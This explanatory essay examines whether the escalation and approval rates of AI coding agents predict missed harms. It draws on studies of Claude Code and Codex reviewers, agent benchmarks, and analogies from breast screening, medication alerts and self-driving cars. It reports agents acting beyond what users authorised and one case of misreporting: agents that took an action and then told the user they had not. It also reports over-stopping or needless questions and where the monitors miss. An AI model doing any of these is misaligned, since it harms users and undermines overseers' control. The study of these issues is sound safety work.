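In March 2026, Anthropic published results for 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

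| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in ordinary work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real dangerous actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful check reviews only the actions that the quick check flagged, and it can release them. It can therefore increase the number of misses but can't reduce it.

With 52 cases, the size of the increase is uncertain. A 17% miss rate is 9 of the 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

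The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the reviewer misses those more often, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

### What a lower rate buys and costs

The table shows what the careful check would achieve at Anthropic's error rates if agents proposed 10,000 actions, of which 10 (0.1%) were dangerous.

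| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions flagged | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| All flags | 858 (8.6%) | 48 (0.5%) |
| Precision | 1% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The careful check removes about 810 flags and lets through, on average, one more dangerous action. Without it, a developer would get about 780 extra false alarms for each extra dangerous action caught, which would be worthwhile only if a dangerous action were at least 780 times as bad as a needless block. If 1% of actions were dangerous, the ratio would fall to about 77.

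Claude Code returns blocked actions to the agent, so these flags are not escalations. A developer could send every flagged action to a person, but then the quick check alone would produce 18 times as many prompts. It would still stop more dangerous actions if the person's detection rate stayed above 89% of what it would be with fewer prompts. But the detection rate of Anthropic's testers fell by more than two-thirds over a long session, so if one person had to answer all the prompts, using the quick check alone could easily let more dangerous actions through.

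### OpenAI's reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex on user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. If the users were always right, its false-alarm rate was 0.9%. But users sometimes approve dangerous requests, so some of the reviewer's denials may have been correct.

OpenAI's reviewer denies 0.9% of the requests it receives, about twice Anthropic's 0.4%. But it receives only requests to leave the sandbox, which made up about 7% of actions in OpenAI's snapshot, so its denials come to less than 0.1% of all actions. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that Codex interrupts work more often.

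OpenAI's ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions for a thorough test, so Trębacz and colleagues also used artificial ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions in one set, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations.

Another test produced a higher result, 96.1%, but it used an easier standard. It counted a whole session as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. A reviewer that caught only half of all dangerous actions would catch 97% of sessions containing five of them, if its misses were independent.

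Outside and internal testers have also tried to get harmful actions past both companies' reviewers. These tests help developers find weaknesses, but the attacks are designed to succeed, so the miss rate is not an estimate of how often the reviewers miss harmful actions in ordinary work.

### Requests with unclear limits

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests in which the user's goal is clear but its limits may not be. In one, the user asks Claude Code to cancel an old job for a particular ticket, but the system also lists jobs with similar names that the user did not mean. Other requests involve deleting branches or stored files and restarting services. A fixed rule determines which targets the user has authorised, and an action that affects any other target counts as unsafe.

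The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Of the unsafe actions, 115 ran, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Many of these never went to the reviewer, because Claude Code exempts edits to project files from review.

| | Unsafe actions that ran | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| File edits exempt from review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
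| Actions the reviewer saw | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Anthropic exempts these edits because users can inspect and undo them with version control. In the test, however, some project files recorded the state of jobs or stored data. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored data, it sometimes edited the file that listed the data instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool available to it and was not trying to evade the reviewer.

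Of the actions the reviewer did see, it blocked 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones, so on these requests its blocks did not separate unsafe actions from safe ones. The 32% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the agent sometimes split a blocked command into several and retried them, and each one could be blocked again.

Even so, 27 of the reviewer's 49 blocks were correct. This 55% precision is far higher than the 17% in the example of 10,000 actions, but only because more than half of the actions here were unsafe.

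The reviewer also blocked more actions when the request concerned an important system, such as a production queue. The share of all actions blocked rose from 11% to 29%, while the share that were unsafe rose only from 51% to 62%. The reviewer caught more unsafe actions on these systems, but its false-alarm rate nearly quadrupled.

The poor results may be partly due to the reviewer's lack of information. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from the reviewer so that malicious instructions in a file or web page cannot influence it. The reviewer therefore receives a command to cancel a job but not the list that shows who owns the job. But giving the reviewer tool outputs and the agent's messages made it less accurate on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. A version that received only the agent's tool calls had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

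The current product's miss rate may differ from the 81% that Ji and colleagues found. They tested one agent model in simulated environments, and their results date from April 2026. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more context, including whether a code upload would go to a public repository and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

### Why the miss rates are hard to compare

The published miss rates for these two reviewers range from under 6% to over 80%.

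| Test | Dangerous actions in the test | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, artificial leaks | 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Generated examples of overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Anthropic, real actions | 52 that someone had refused or flagged | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions | 91 that went beyond the user's authorisation | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | The same 91, plus 51 exempt file edits | 81.0% |

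Four of the five rows concern Claude Code's reviewer, so differences between companies cannot explain most of the range. The test cases also differ in difficulty. Posting passwords to an unknown website is suspicious whatever the user wanted, but cancelling a job may be right or wrong depending on who owns it. In the experiment with paid testers, the commands were clearly dangerous, and the same reviewer blocked 89% of them.

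The tests also define danger differently, which can affect their results. Ji and colleagues count any action outside the user's authorisation as dangerous, even if it does little damage. OpenAI's reviewer caught 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or external uploads, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. According to Trębacz and colleagues, most of the missed cases were not serious enough to deny, and researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

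A test of the reviewer alone also leaves out everything that the rules or the sandbox allow without review. That is the right test for a developer trying to improve the reviewer, but a user who wants to know how much harm gets through needs a test of the whole system.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by running several approval systems on the same tasks. They left out Codex because its default sandbox sends the reviewer only requests to leave the workspace, so most of the harms in their tests would never have reached the reviewer. They included Claude Code's auto mode but ran its reviewer on an OpenAI model, so the results may not match those of the product people use.

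The first set contained 682 ordinary development tasks with a hidden danger, such as leaking a password. Agents caused harm in 14.8% of them with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval system. In the second set, the user asked the agent to run a tool that also deleted or overwrote a file. Agents caused harm in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 71.6% without an approval system.

These figures are shares of tasks that ended in harm, so they depend on the agent as well as the reviewer. With no approval system, replacing one agent model with another raised the share in the first set from 19.7% to 52.7%, a much bigger difference than any of the approval systems made.

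### Giving the reviewer more information

Moving a threshold trades false alarms for misses, but better information can reduce both. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network disconnected, and records which files the command changed and what it tried to send. A model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

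Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless version that had the same request and command but different code inside the tool. The table shows how the same reviewing model performed when given different information.

| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
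| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the model could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless twins. When it was given those effects, it blocked almost none of the twins and prevented more harm than when it had only the conversation. In one case, a migration shrank a database from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to show that data had disappeared.

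Wu and colleagues designed the second set of tasks, and the hidden file damage in it is of a kind Caper can observe. Neither set included a program that detects the trial run and waits until afterward to do harm. Caper cannot reverse an email or a network request, so a developer has to stop these from leaving the sandbox during the trial.

### How readily models escalate

Agents also decide for themselves when to ask a person, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models differ greatly in how readily they do so. They gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

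The researchers told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases, to separate its willingness to escalate from its confidence. For example, a model might be told that 91% of applicants with a high credit score had received a loan. All eight models escalated less as this accuracy rose. The researchers fitted a line to each model's results and calculated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

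| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A value over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the prediction were certain to be right. Model size did not predict how readily a model escalated. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalated much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

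The best threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with an escalation, so the researchers told two of the models that an error was four times as bad, which makes 75% the right value. This information alone raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct decisions only from 62% to 64%. When the model could also reason at length, the share rose to 79%. With both the information and longer reasoning, GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 87%.

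Training Qwen3.5-9B worked better still. The researchers used examples that calculated the expected loss from an error and compared it with the loss from asking. The trained model made the right choice in at least 98% of cases, including in film recommendations, which the training had left out.

However, the trained model still needed someone to tell it how accurate the prediction was. Without that figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. When an error counted as four times as bad as asking a question, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right. Training had corrected how it weighed errors against questions, but not how it estimated its own accuracy. An agent about to delete a folder rarely has a reliable figure for its chance of being right.

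The experiment is also limited because its fitted lines simplify noisy results, its decisions had only two possible answers, and all eight models are behind today's best. It still shows that two models can have very different escalation rates on the same work.

### Whether agents ask at the right moment

An agent can escalate often and still ask about the wrong things. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks, altered to remove essential information or add ambiguities and contradictions. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a quick stop is. The agent usually discovers such gaps only after it starts work. It can then question a simulated colleague, which supplies the missing information only if the question is about one of the gaps.

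The benchmark measures recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that concern a real gap. An agent that asked one question about each of four gaps out of five, plus 46 irrelevant questions, would have a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%.

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. It found 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. A similar share of GPT-5.3-Codex's questions were relevant (55%), but it found only 14% of the gaps. On programming tasks, no model found more than 36% of the gaps.

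Models have improved quickly since then. By December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 had solved 79.7% of all tasks on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* and Claude Fable 5.2 had solved 77.3%, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4. Some of the change since April may come from the test itself, because Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3%, whereas its April results averaged about 24%. The leaderboard score is the share of tasks solved, so a model could do well while asking many needless questions.

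Changing an agent's instructions can affect how often it asks as much as changing its model can. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave Codex an extra tool for asking questions and instructions requiring it to ask when information was missing. On the same kind of task, its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 7% to 53%. Similar instructions added only 0.9 questions per attempt in Claude Code, which responded more to a rule against inferring missing answers from the existing code.

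More questions were useful here because every task had gaps that only the colleague could fill. In work with complete instructions, the same change might produce mostly needless questions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop too rarely or too often, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task is nearly identical, but one change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always stops scores zero.

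The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. On average, the models were right in 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should stop. They were no more likely to stop when the task would change something than when it only required a report, which suggests they did not adjust their caution to the possible damage.

Models that got better at doing tasks did not always get better at knowing when to stop. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting and worse at stopping. These results predate the latest models, so the scores may have risen since, as they have on HiL-Bench.

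Some agents stopped too late. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have stopped, agents took the action and then either told the user they had not taken it or asked what to do. A log that counts questions could record such a run as an escalation, even though the harm had already happened.

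### When the rate changes but the danger does not

In the earlier example of the cost threshold, the agent proposed 1,000 actions, with a 99.9% chance of being right on 900, 95% on 80 and 60% on 20. If, as a simplification, each model asked whenever its chance of being right was below its value in the table of eight models, GPT-5-mini would escalate none of these actions, Qwen3.5-397B would escalate 20 and Llama 3.3 70B would escalate all 1,000. The escalation rates would be 0%, 2% and 100%, although the proposed actions contain 12.9 expected errors in each case.

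Changing the reviewer's settings can have a similar effect. In the example of 10,000 actions, adding the careful check reduces the share flagged from 8.6% to 0.5%, but the agents propose ten dangerous actions either way. A manager who saw only the falling rate might conclude that the agents had become safer, when the reviewer was letting slightly more of the dangerous actions through.

A developer can test whether a new reviewer changed the escalation rate by running the old and new reviewers on the same saved actions. Any difference beyond normal variation between runs comes from the reviewer. A new agent model is harder to test because it may propose different actions, so the developer has to give the old and new models the same tasks and compare what they propose as well as how often they ask.

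## Whether escalation rates predict missed harms

To learn whether an escalation rate predicts missed harms, researchers must compare places with different rates and find out what happened to the cases nobody escalated. Researchers have done this on a large scale in breast screening. Radiologists examine X-ray images of women without symptoms and recall a small share of them for further tests, so the recall rate corresponds to an escalation rate. Some of the women they don't recall develop symptoms and are diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Doctors call these cases interval cancers, and each may be a cancer that the radiologist missed.

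### Recall rates and interval cancers

Burnside, Vulkan and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Screening Mammography Recall Rate and Interval Cancers*, analysed 5.1 million screenings of women aged 50 to 70 at 84 UK units between April 2005 and March 2008. The recall rate averaged 4.56% and ranged from 1.64% to 8.42%. Screening found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 3.1 per 1,000 were interval cancers, diagnosed in the three years after screening.

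Units that recalled more women had fewer interval cancers, about one fewer for every 80 to 84 extra recalls. In the statistical model, a recall rate one percentage point higher was associated with 3.8% fewer interval cancers (95% interval 1.7% to 6.0%). Given that uncertainty, the number of extra recalls per interval cancer avoided could be from about 54 to 190.

An escalation rate can therefore predict misses, but only weakly. The highest recall rate is five times the lowest, but the model predicts only about a quarter fewer interval cancers at that rate, about 2.7 per 1,000 women compared with 3.5.

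A single unit's recall rate is even less useful for predicting its interval cancers. A typical unit screened about 20,000 women a year and could expect about 63 interval cancers among them. The model predicts 71 at the lowest recall rate and 54 at the highest, but chance alone would make the yearly number vary between about 48 and 79. Burnside and colleagues could detect the relationship because they had three years of data from every unit.

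The units may also have differed in equipment, staff or the health of local women, so the extra recalls may not explain the whole difference. There was no clear relationship among women aged 55 to 59, although there was one in the age groups on either side.

### Where extra recalls stop helping

Breast screening programmes have traditionally set a maximum recall rate, because recalls cause anxiety and cost money. According to RSNA's *Fewer Recalls Associated with Higher Rates of Interval Breast Cancers* (2018), the publisher's release on a study by Burnside and colleagues, there was no agreed minimum. The researchers argue that programmes should consider one.

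Blanks, Wallis and colleagues (2018), in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, used 11.3 million English breast screenings to estimate the useful range of recall rates. In their model, units find fewer and fewer cancers as the recall rate drops below 4.6% at a woman's first screening or 2.6% at later ones. A rate of 7% at first screenings and 4% at later ones is enough to find almost all the invasive and high-risk cancers that screening can detect, and almost all the extra recalls above those rates are false alarms.

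This does not contradict the finding of one fewer interval cancer per 80 to 84 recalls. Burnside and colleagues fitted a single slope to all units, so their estimate cannot show where the benefit levels off. It is an average, and an extra recall is probably worth more at a unit that recalls 2% of women than at one that recalls 8%.

As the recall rate rose, screening did keep finding more of the less dangerous abnormalities, those of low or intermediate grade confined to the milk ducts. If a programme counted every abnormality found as a success, recalling more women would therefore always seem beneficial. Similarly, if a developer counts every unauthorised action as a harm, however trivial, more escalation will always seem to help.

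Comparing units doesn't show whether a higher recall rate or some other difference between them reduced the misses. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying different thresholds for the same radiologists and images. During normal work in the Dutch programme, 21 radiologists made 40,829 readings, rating how suspicious each image looked on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers later learned which women had been diagnosed with cancer within two years.

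The radiologists wanted to recall women in 2.26% of readings, including 236 of the 315 readings (75%) in which the woman had cancer. From the ratings, van der Waal and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the radiologists had been more or less willing to recall.

| Change in the share of readings flagged | Change in cancers found per 1,000 readings | Recalls saved or added per cancer lost or gained |
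|---|---|---|
| 1 point lower | 0.65 fewer | 15 |
| 0.5 points lower | 0.27 fewer | 19 |
| 0.5 points higher | 0.14 more | 36 |
| 1 point higher | 0.29 more | 34 |

Lowering the rate by a point would therefore lose more than twice as many cancer detections as raising it by a point would gain. These figures are for a single radiologist, but two read every image in the Dutch programme, so the programme as a whole may gain or lose less.

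The best rate also depends on the programme. The table gives targets and estimates that van der Waal and colleagues and RSNA report.

| Programme | First screening | Later screenings |
|---|---|---|
| UK, maximum given in 2018 | under 7% | under 5% |
| UK, current guideline | under 7% | under 3% |
| European guidelines of 2006 | under 5% | under 3% |
| Netherlands, all screenings together | under 2.5% | under 2.5% |
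| US, best range in two studies, all screenings together | 7–9% or 12–14% | 7–9% or 12–14% |

A US programme that adopted the Dutch target would recall less than half as many women as either US study recommends. US and Dutch programmes screen women at different intervals, train radiologists differently and serve populations with different risks. If the best rate varies this much for one disease and one type of image, a single target for all AI agents would have little basis.

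### Not every interval cancer was a miss

An interval cancer may have been invisible at the previous screening, or may not yet have existed. In *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes*, Blanch, Sala and colleagues (2014) had panels of radiologists re-examine the images for 1,012 interval cancers in Spain.

| What the radiologists concluded | Share of interval cancers |
|---|---|
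| The screening image looked normal or benign, and the cancer appeared later | 48.2% |
| The screening image showed a suspicious abnormality | 23.2% |
| The screening image showed faint, non-specific signs | 17.2% |
| The cancer was invisible even on the image taken at diagnosis | 11.3% |

Only about a quarter of the interval cancers were clear misses, or about 40% if faint signs count. Changing the recall threshold could not have caught most of the others from the screening images. This helps explain why a large difference in recall rates goes with a small difference in interval cancers.

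Blanks, Wallis and colleagues (2020) estimated in *An analysis of screen-detected invasive cancers by grade* that English breast screening is only 26% as good at finding small cancers of the most aggressive grade as at finding small cancers of the least aggressive grade. They think this is probably because small aggressive cancers often have no identifiable features on the image. Better imaging would help more than a higher recall rate. Similarly, when an AI agent's approval prompt shows only `python script.py`, asking for approval more often does not show the reviewer what the script does.

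Counting interval cancers can also understate the number of misses. Mordang, Gubern-Mérida and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of early detection of calcifications associated with breast cancer*, examined 325 cancers from a Dutch region, all visible as tiny calcium deposits. In 177 of them (54.5%), the deposits were visible on an earlier image that had not led to a recall. Of those 177, 59 became interval cancers. The programme found the other 118 at a later screening, so a count of interval cancers would leave out two-thirds of these misses.

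The reviewing radiologist had hindsight, and similar deposits are often harmless. Even so, 68% of the 177 cancers had become invasive by the time of diagnosis. Because two radiologists had read each image, Mordang and colleagues think those readers probably saw the deposits but judged them not suspicious enough. If so, a low recall rate was a direct cause of the misses.

When an investigator traces harm back to an agent's actions, some of those actions will have looked safe given what anyone could have known at the time. The investigator will also miss actions that should have been escalated but did no visible damage, perhaps because a colleague restored a deleted file before anyone needed it.

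### Harm after overridden medication alerts

Doctors do further tests on women recalled after breast screening, but a medication alert leads only to a quick decision by the prescriber, much like an approval prompt from an AI agent. Clinicians override most of these alerts, often with good reason, so studies of harm have to separate justified overrides from mistaken ones.

*Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) puts the increase in harm after inappropriate overrides at up to sixfold. That figure comes from the team's earlier work in six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, where pharmacists judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. When patients received the drug, possible or definite harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for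 age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of harm were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override (95% interval 4.63 to 7.71). The people who assessed harm did not know how the pharmacists had classified the override.

Most of the harm nevertheless followed appropriate overrides, because these were much more common. The published rates imply that about 43 of the 56 cases of harm followed an appropriate override and about 13 an inappropriate one. A patient can be harmed even when the doctor was right to accept the risk. In 52 of the 56 cases, the harm could also have had another cause.

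The override rate alone would not show which alerts clinicians were handling badly. Poly and colleagues list figures for three types of alert in these intensive care units. The last column is the share of alerts overridden multiplied by the share of those overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
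|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 54 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12 |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 2 |

Clinicians overrode dose alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but their overrides of dose alerts were wrong more than four times as often. The last column is approximate because the reviewers assessed only selected alerts of each type. The third row shows that a very low override rate does tell us something, because clinicians who override only 2.3% of alerts cannot wrongly override more than 2.3%.

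The later study of dose alerts provides weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. Wong and colleagues report that harm followed 5.0 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 of every 100 appropriate ones, again counting only overrides after which the patient received the drug. But the first rate is based on one case among 20 overrides, and the second on 10 cases among 791. Wong and colleagues describe the difference as highly significant (p < 0.001), yet Fisher's exact test, the method they name, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for these counts.

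Patients received the drug after 63% of the appropriate overrides but only 13% of the inappropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers themselves caught many of the mistakes in time. Across all overrides, including those where the drug was never given, harm followed 0.8% of the appropriate ones and 0.6% of the inappropriate ones, so the difference in harm rates disappears. An AI agent usually runs a command as soon as the user approves it, without anyone else checking it first.

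All five studies of harm that Poly and colleagues reviewed found more of it after inappropriate overrides, although three of the five came from Wong's group. One of these three covered more than 47,000 overridden alerts but identified only 7 cases of harm, according to *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website about patient safety. The direction of the effect is therefore consistent across the studies, but its size is uncertain.

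A developer who wanted to use Claude Code's 97% approval rate to predict harm would first have to find out how many of the approvals were mistakes.

### When more reports are a good sign

Hospital staff also decide for themselves whether to report an accident or a near miss. Regulators in England have used the number of reports to judge how safe a hospital is. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) tested this measure with 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital organisations.

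In 2011, the typical hospital received 5.9 incident reports per 100 admissions. Reporting rates were unrelated to hospitals' death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were (a correlation of −0.01), or to patients' ratings of their care (0.09). Reporting rates were somewhat higher where staff said the hospital encouraged reporting (0.26) and lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18).

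The national total rose from about 67,000 reports in 2003–2005 to almost 1.1 million in 2013. Staff were reporting a larger share of incidents, since hospitals clearly had not become that much more dangerous. That share was probably still small. Howell and colleagues cite a review of patients' records which found that the system captured only about 5% of harmful errors. They conclude that regulators should not use reporting rates to assess hospital safety.

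Death rates and patients' ratings are rough measures of safety, so a weak relationship could have escaped notice. The severity of the incidents may also matter. *The relationships between patient safety culture and sentinel events*, a study of hospitals in Saudi Arabia, looked only at the most serious incidents and found that hospitals reported fewer of them where staff rated teamwork and communication more highly. This may be because a hospital can easily fail to report a near miss but not a death during surgery, which would make the number of serious reports closer to the number of serious events.

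An agent's decision to ask a question is voluntary, like a nurse's decision to file an incident report. A new model that asks twice as often may be running into more problems, or it may be recognising a larger share of them. On HiL-Bench, for example, Codex solved far more tasks after its instructions led it to ask more questions.

### Self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually have a safety driver on board. If the driver takes over, or the car's system gives up control, the event is called a disengagement. California requires companies to report their disengagements and the miles they drove. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the lowest rate any manufacturer reported there in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles.

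According to the same work, such rates are hard to compare because the reports do not record what types of road the cars used, and the technology changes between years and even within a year. A company testing a new component will also probably have more disengagements than one demonstrating a finished system. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) concludes that without information on where and when the cars drove, the reports often cannot show how safe one system is compared with another or with a human driver.

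Linking disengagements to crashes has also proved difficult. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched California's disengagement reports from 2015 to 2019 with its crash records. Some disengagements in the crash records were missing from the disengagement reports. Companies described causes in their own words, and it was not always clear whether the driver or the car had initiated the disengagement. The matched records show what preceded particular crashes, but not whether companies with lower disengagement rates crash less.

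*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) states that the disengagement rate for self-driving cars "is not a safety indicator". One reason is that safety drivers' ability to supervise changes as the car improves. A driver who rarely has to act may become slower to notice a problem, and the rate then falls partly because the driver misses more. The paper also warns that publishing the rate gives companies an incentive to improve the number instead of safety. A company could lower the rate by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, just as a developer could lower an agent's escalation rate by telling it not to ask.

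### Serious harm in flagged Claude Code sessions

The closest evidence for AI agents comes from real Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

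Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a model reviews the actions. Anthropic found that the share was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89%. People receive far more prompts with manual approval than in auto mode, so the higher escalation rate was associated with more harm. In breast screening, a higher rate was associated with fewer misses. These findings are compatible because the UK units all used the same kind of review and differed mainly in how often they recalled women, whereas Anthropic compared two different reviewers.

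If both groups of flagged sessions had contained the same number of dangerous attempts, and the reviewers had performed as they did in that experiment, serious harm would have been about eight times as common with manual approval as with automatic review. It was actually 2.6 times as common. Users may be more careful with their own systems than the testers were, or the automatic reviewer may do worse in real work than on clearly dangerous commands. The groups may also have differed from the start.

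The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, and no serious harm occurred in the others. Serious harm would then have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto sessions, which reverses the result. The result reverses whenever auto sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual sessions. They might be, since an agent that works longer without stopping has more opportunities to do something suspicious. Anthropic does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode or the reasons for flagging them.

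If the systems also flag dangerous attempts that the automatic reviewer then blocks, those sessions count as harmless and lower the percentage for auto mode. Part of the gap would then reflect successful blocking, which is what Anthropic wanted to measure, but the percentage would no longer describe how risky an ordinary session is.

People who used auto mode may have differed from those who didn't. Auto mode became the default only in August 2026, so those who used it in May and June had chosen it, or their employers had. They may have been more experienced, or have worked at companies with better backups and stricter access controls. They may also have given their agents harder and riskier tasks, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit of auto mode.

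Users in sessions with manual approval also did not necessarily see every action, because many had written very broad allow rules that let actions run without a prompt. Auto mode sets those rules aside. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from unprompted actions, a problem that calls for narrower rules, rather than from prompts that users approved carelessly, which would call for better review.

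The model that graded the sessions will have made mistakes, but mistakes that affect both groups equally could not have created the gap. If it wrongly reported serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions in each group and missed no real cases, the true shares would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, and the ratio would be larger than published. The comparison would be misleading if the model judged the groups differently. It might treat a user's click on "Yes" as an explicit request, which would hide some of the harm in the manual sessions.

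Anthropic also does not report how many sessions it graded. The difference of 3.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance if each group had 100 sessions, whereas with 1,000 in each, the 95% interval would be about 2.1 to 5.7 percentage points. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, as it did in the experiment on paid testers.

The result is still evidence against the assumption that more prompts mean less harm, but it does not show whether the escalation rate predicts harm among users who work in the same mode. To test that, Anthropic would have to compare the escalation rates of many similar teams with the harm each team later suffered, as Burnside and colleagues did for screening units.

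### When a rate can predict misses

Four conditions make the recall rate informative in breast screening. The table shows how far they hold in the other settings.

| Setting | Similar cases | Stable threshold | Competent second look | Follow-up of cases not escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Mostly, within one programme | Mostly, until the technology changes | Yes | Yes, through later diagnoses |
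| Medication alerts | Only within one type of alert | Yes, while the software's rules stay the same | Varies | Rarely |
| Incident reports | No | No, it depends on the hospital's culture | Varies | Rarely |
| Disengagements | No, roads differ | No, cars and drivers change | Usually, a trained driver | Partly, through crash reports |
| Approval prompts for agents | No, tasks differ widely | No, users, models and settings change | Often not | Rarely |

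The cases need to be similar because a high escalation rate may only reflect more dangerous work. Across European breast-screening programmes, the share of first screenings with a positive result ranged from 2.9% to 19.8%, and van der Waal and colleagues note that substantial differences remained after adjustment for age and other factors. A developer could get closest to similar cases by comparing teams that do the same kind of work, such as routine updates to similar websites.

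A change in the escalation rate shows that reviewers have become more or less cautious only if nothing else has changed. New equipment can change how many problems reviewers find without changing the rate. When English breast screening units replaced film with digital images, Blanks and colleagues found that the recall rate hardly changed, but the number of cancers detected rose by 14%, from 6.95 to 7.95 per 1,000 screenings. The recall rate alone would not have shown this improvement. Developers of AI agents replace the model or adjust the reviewer much more often than hospitals replace their X-ray machines.

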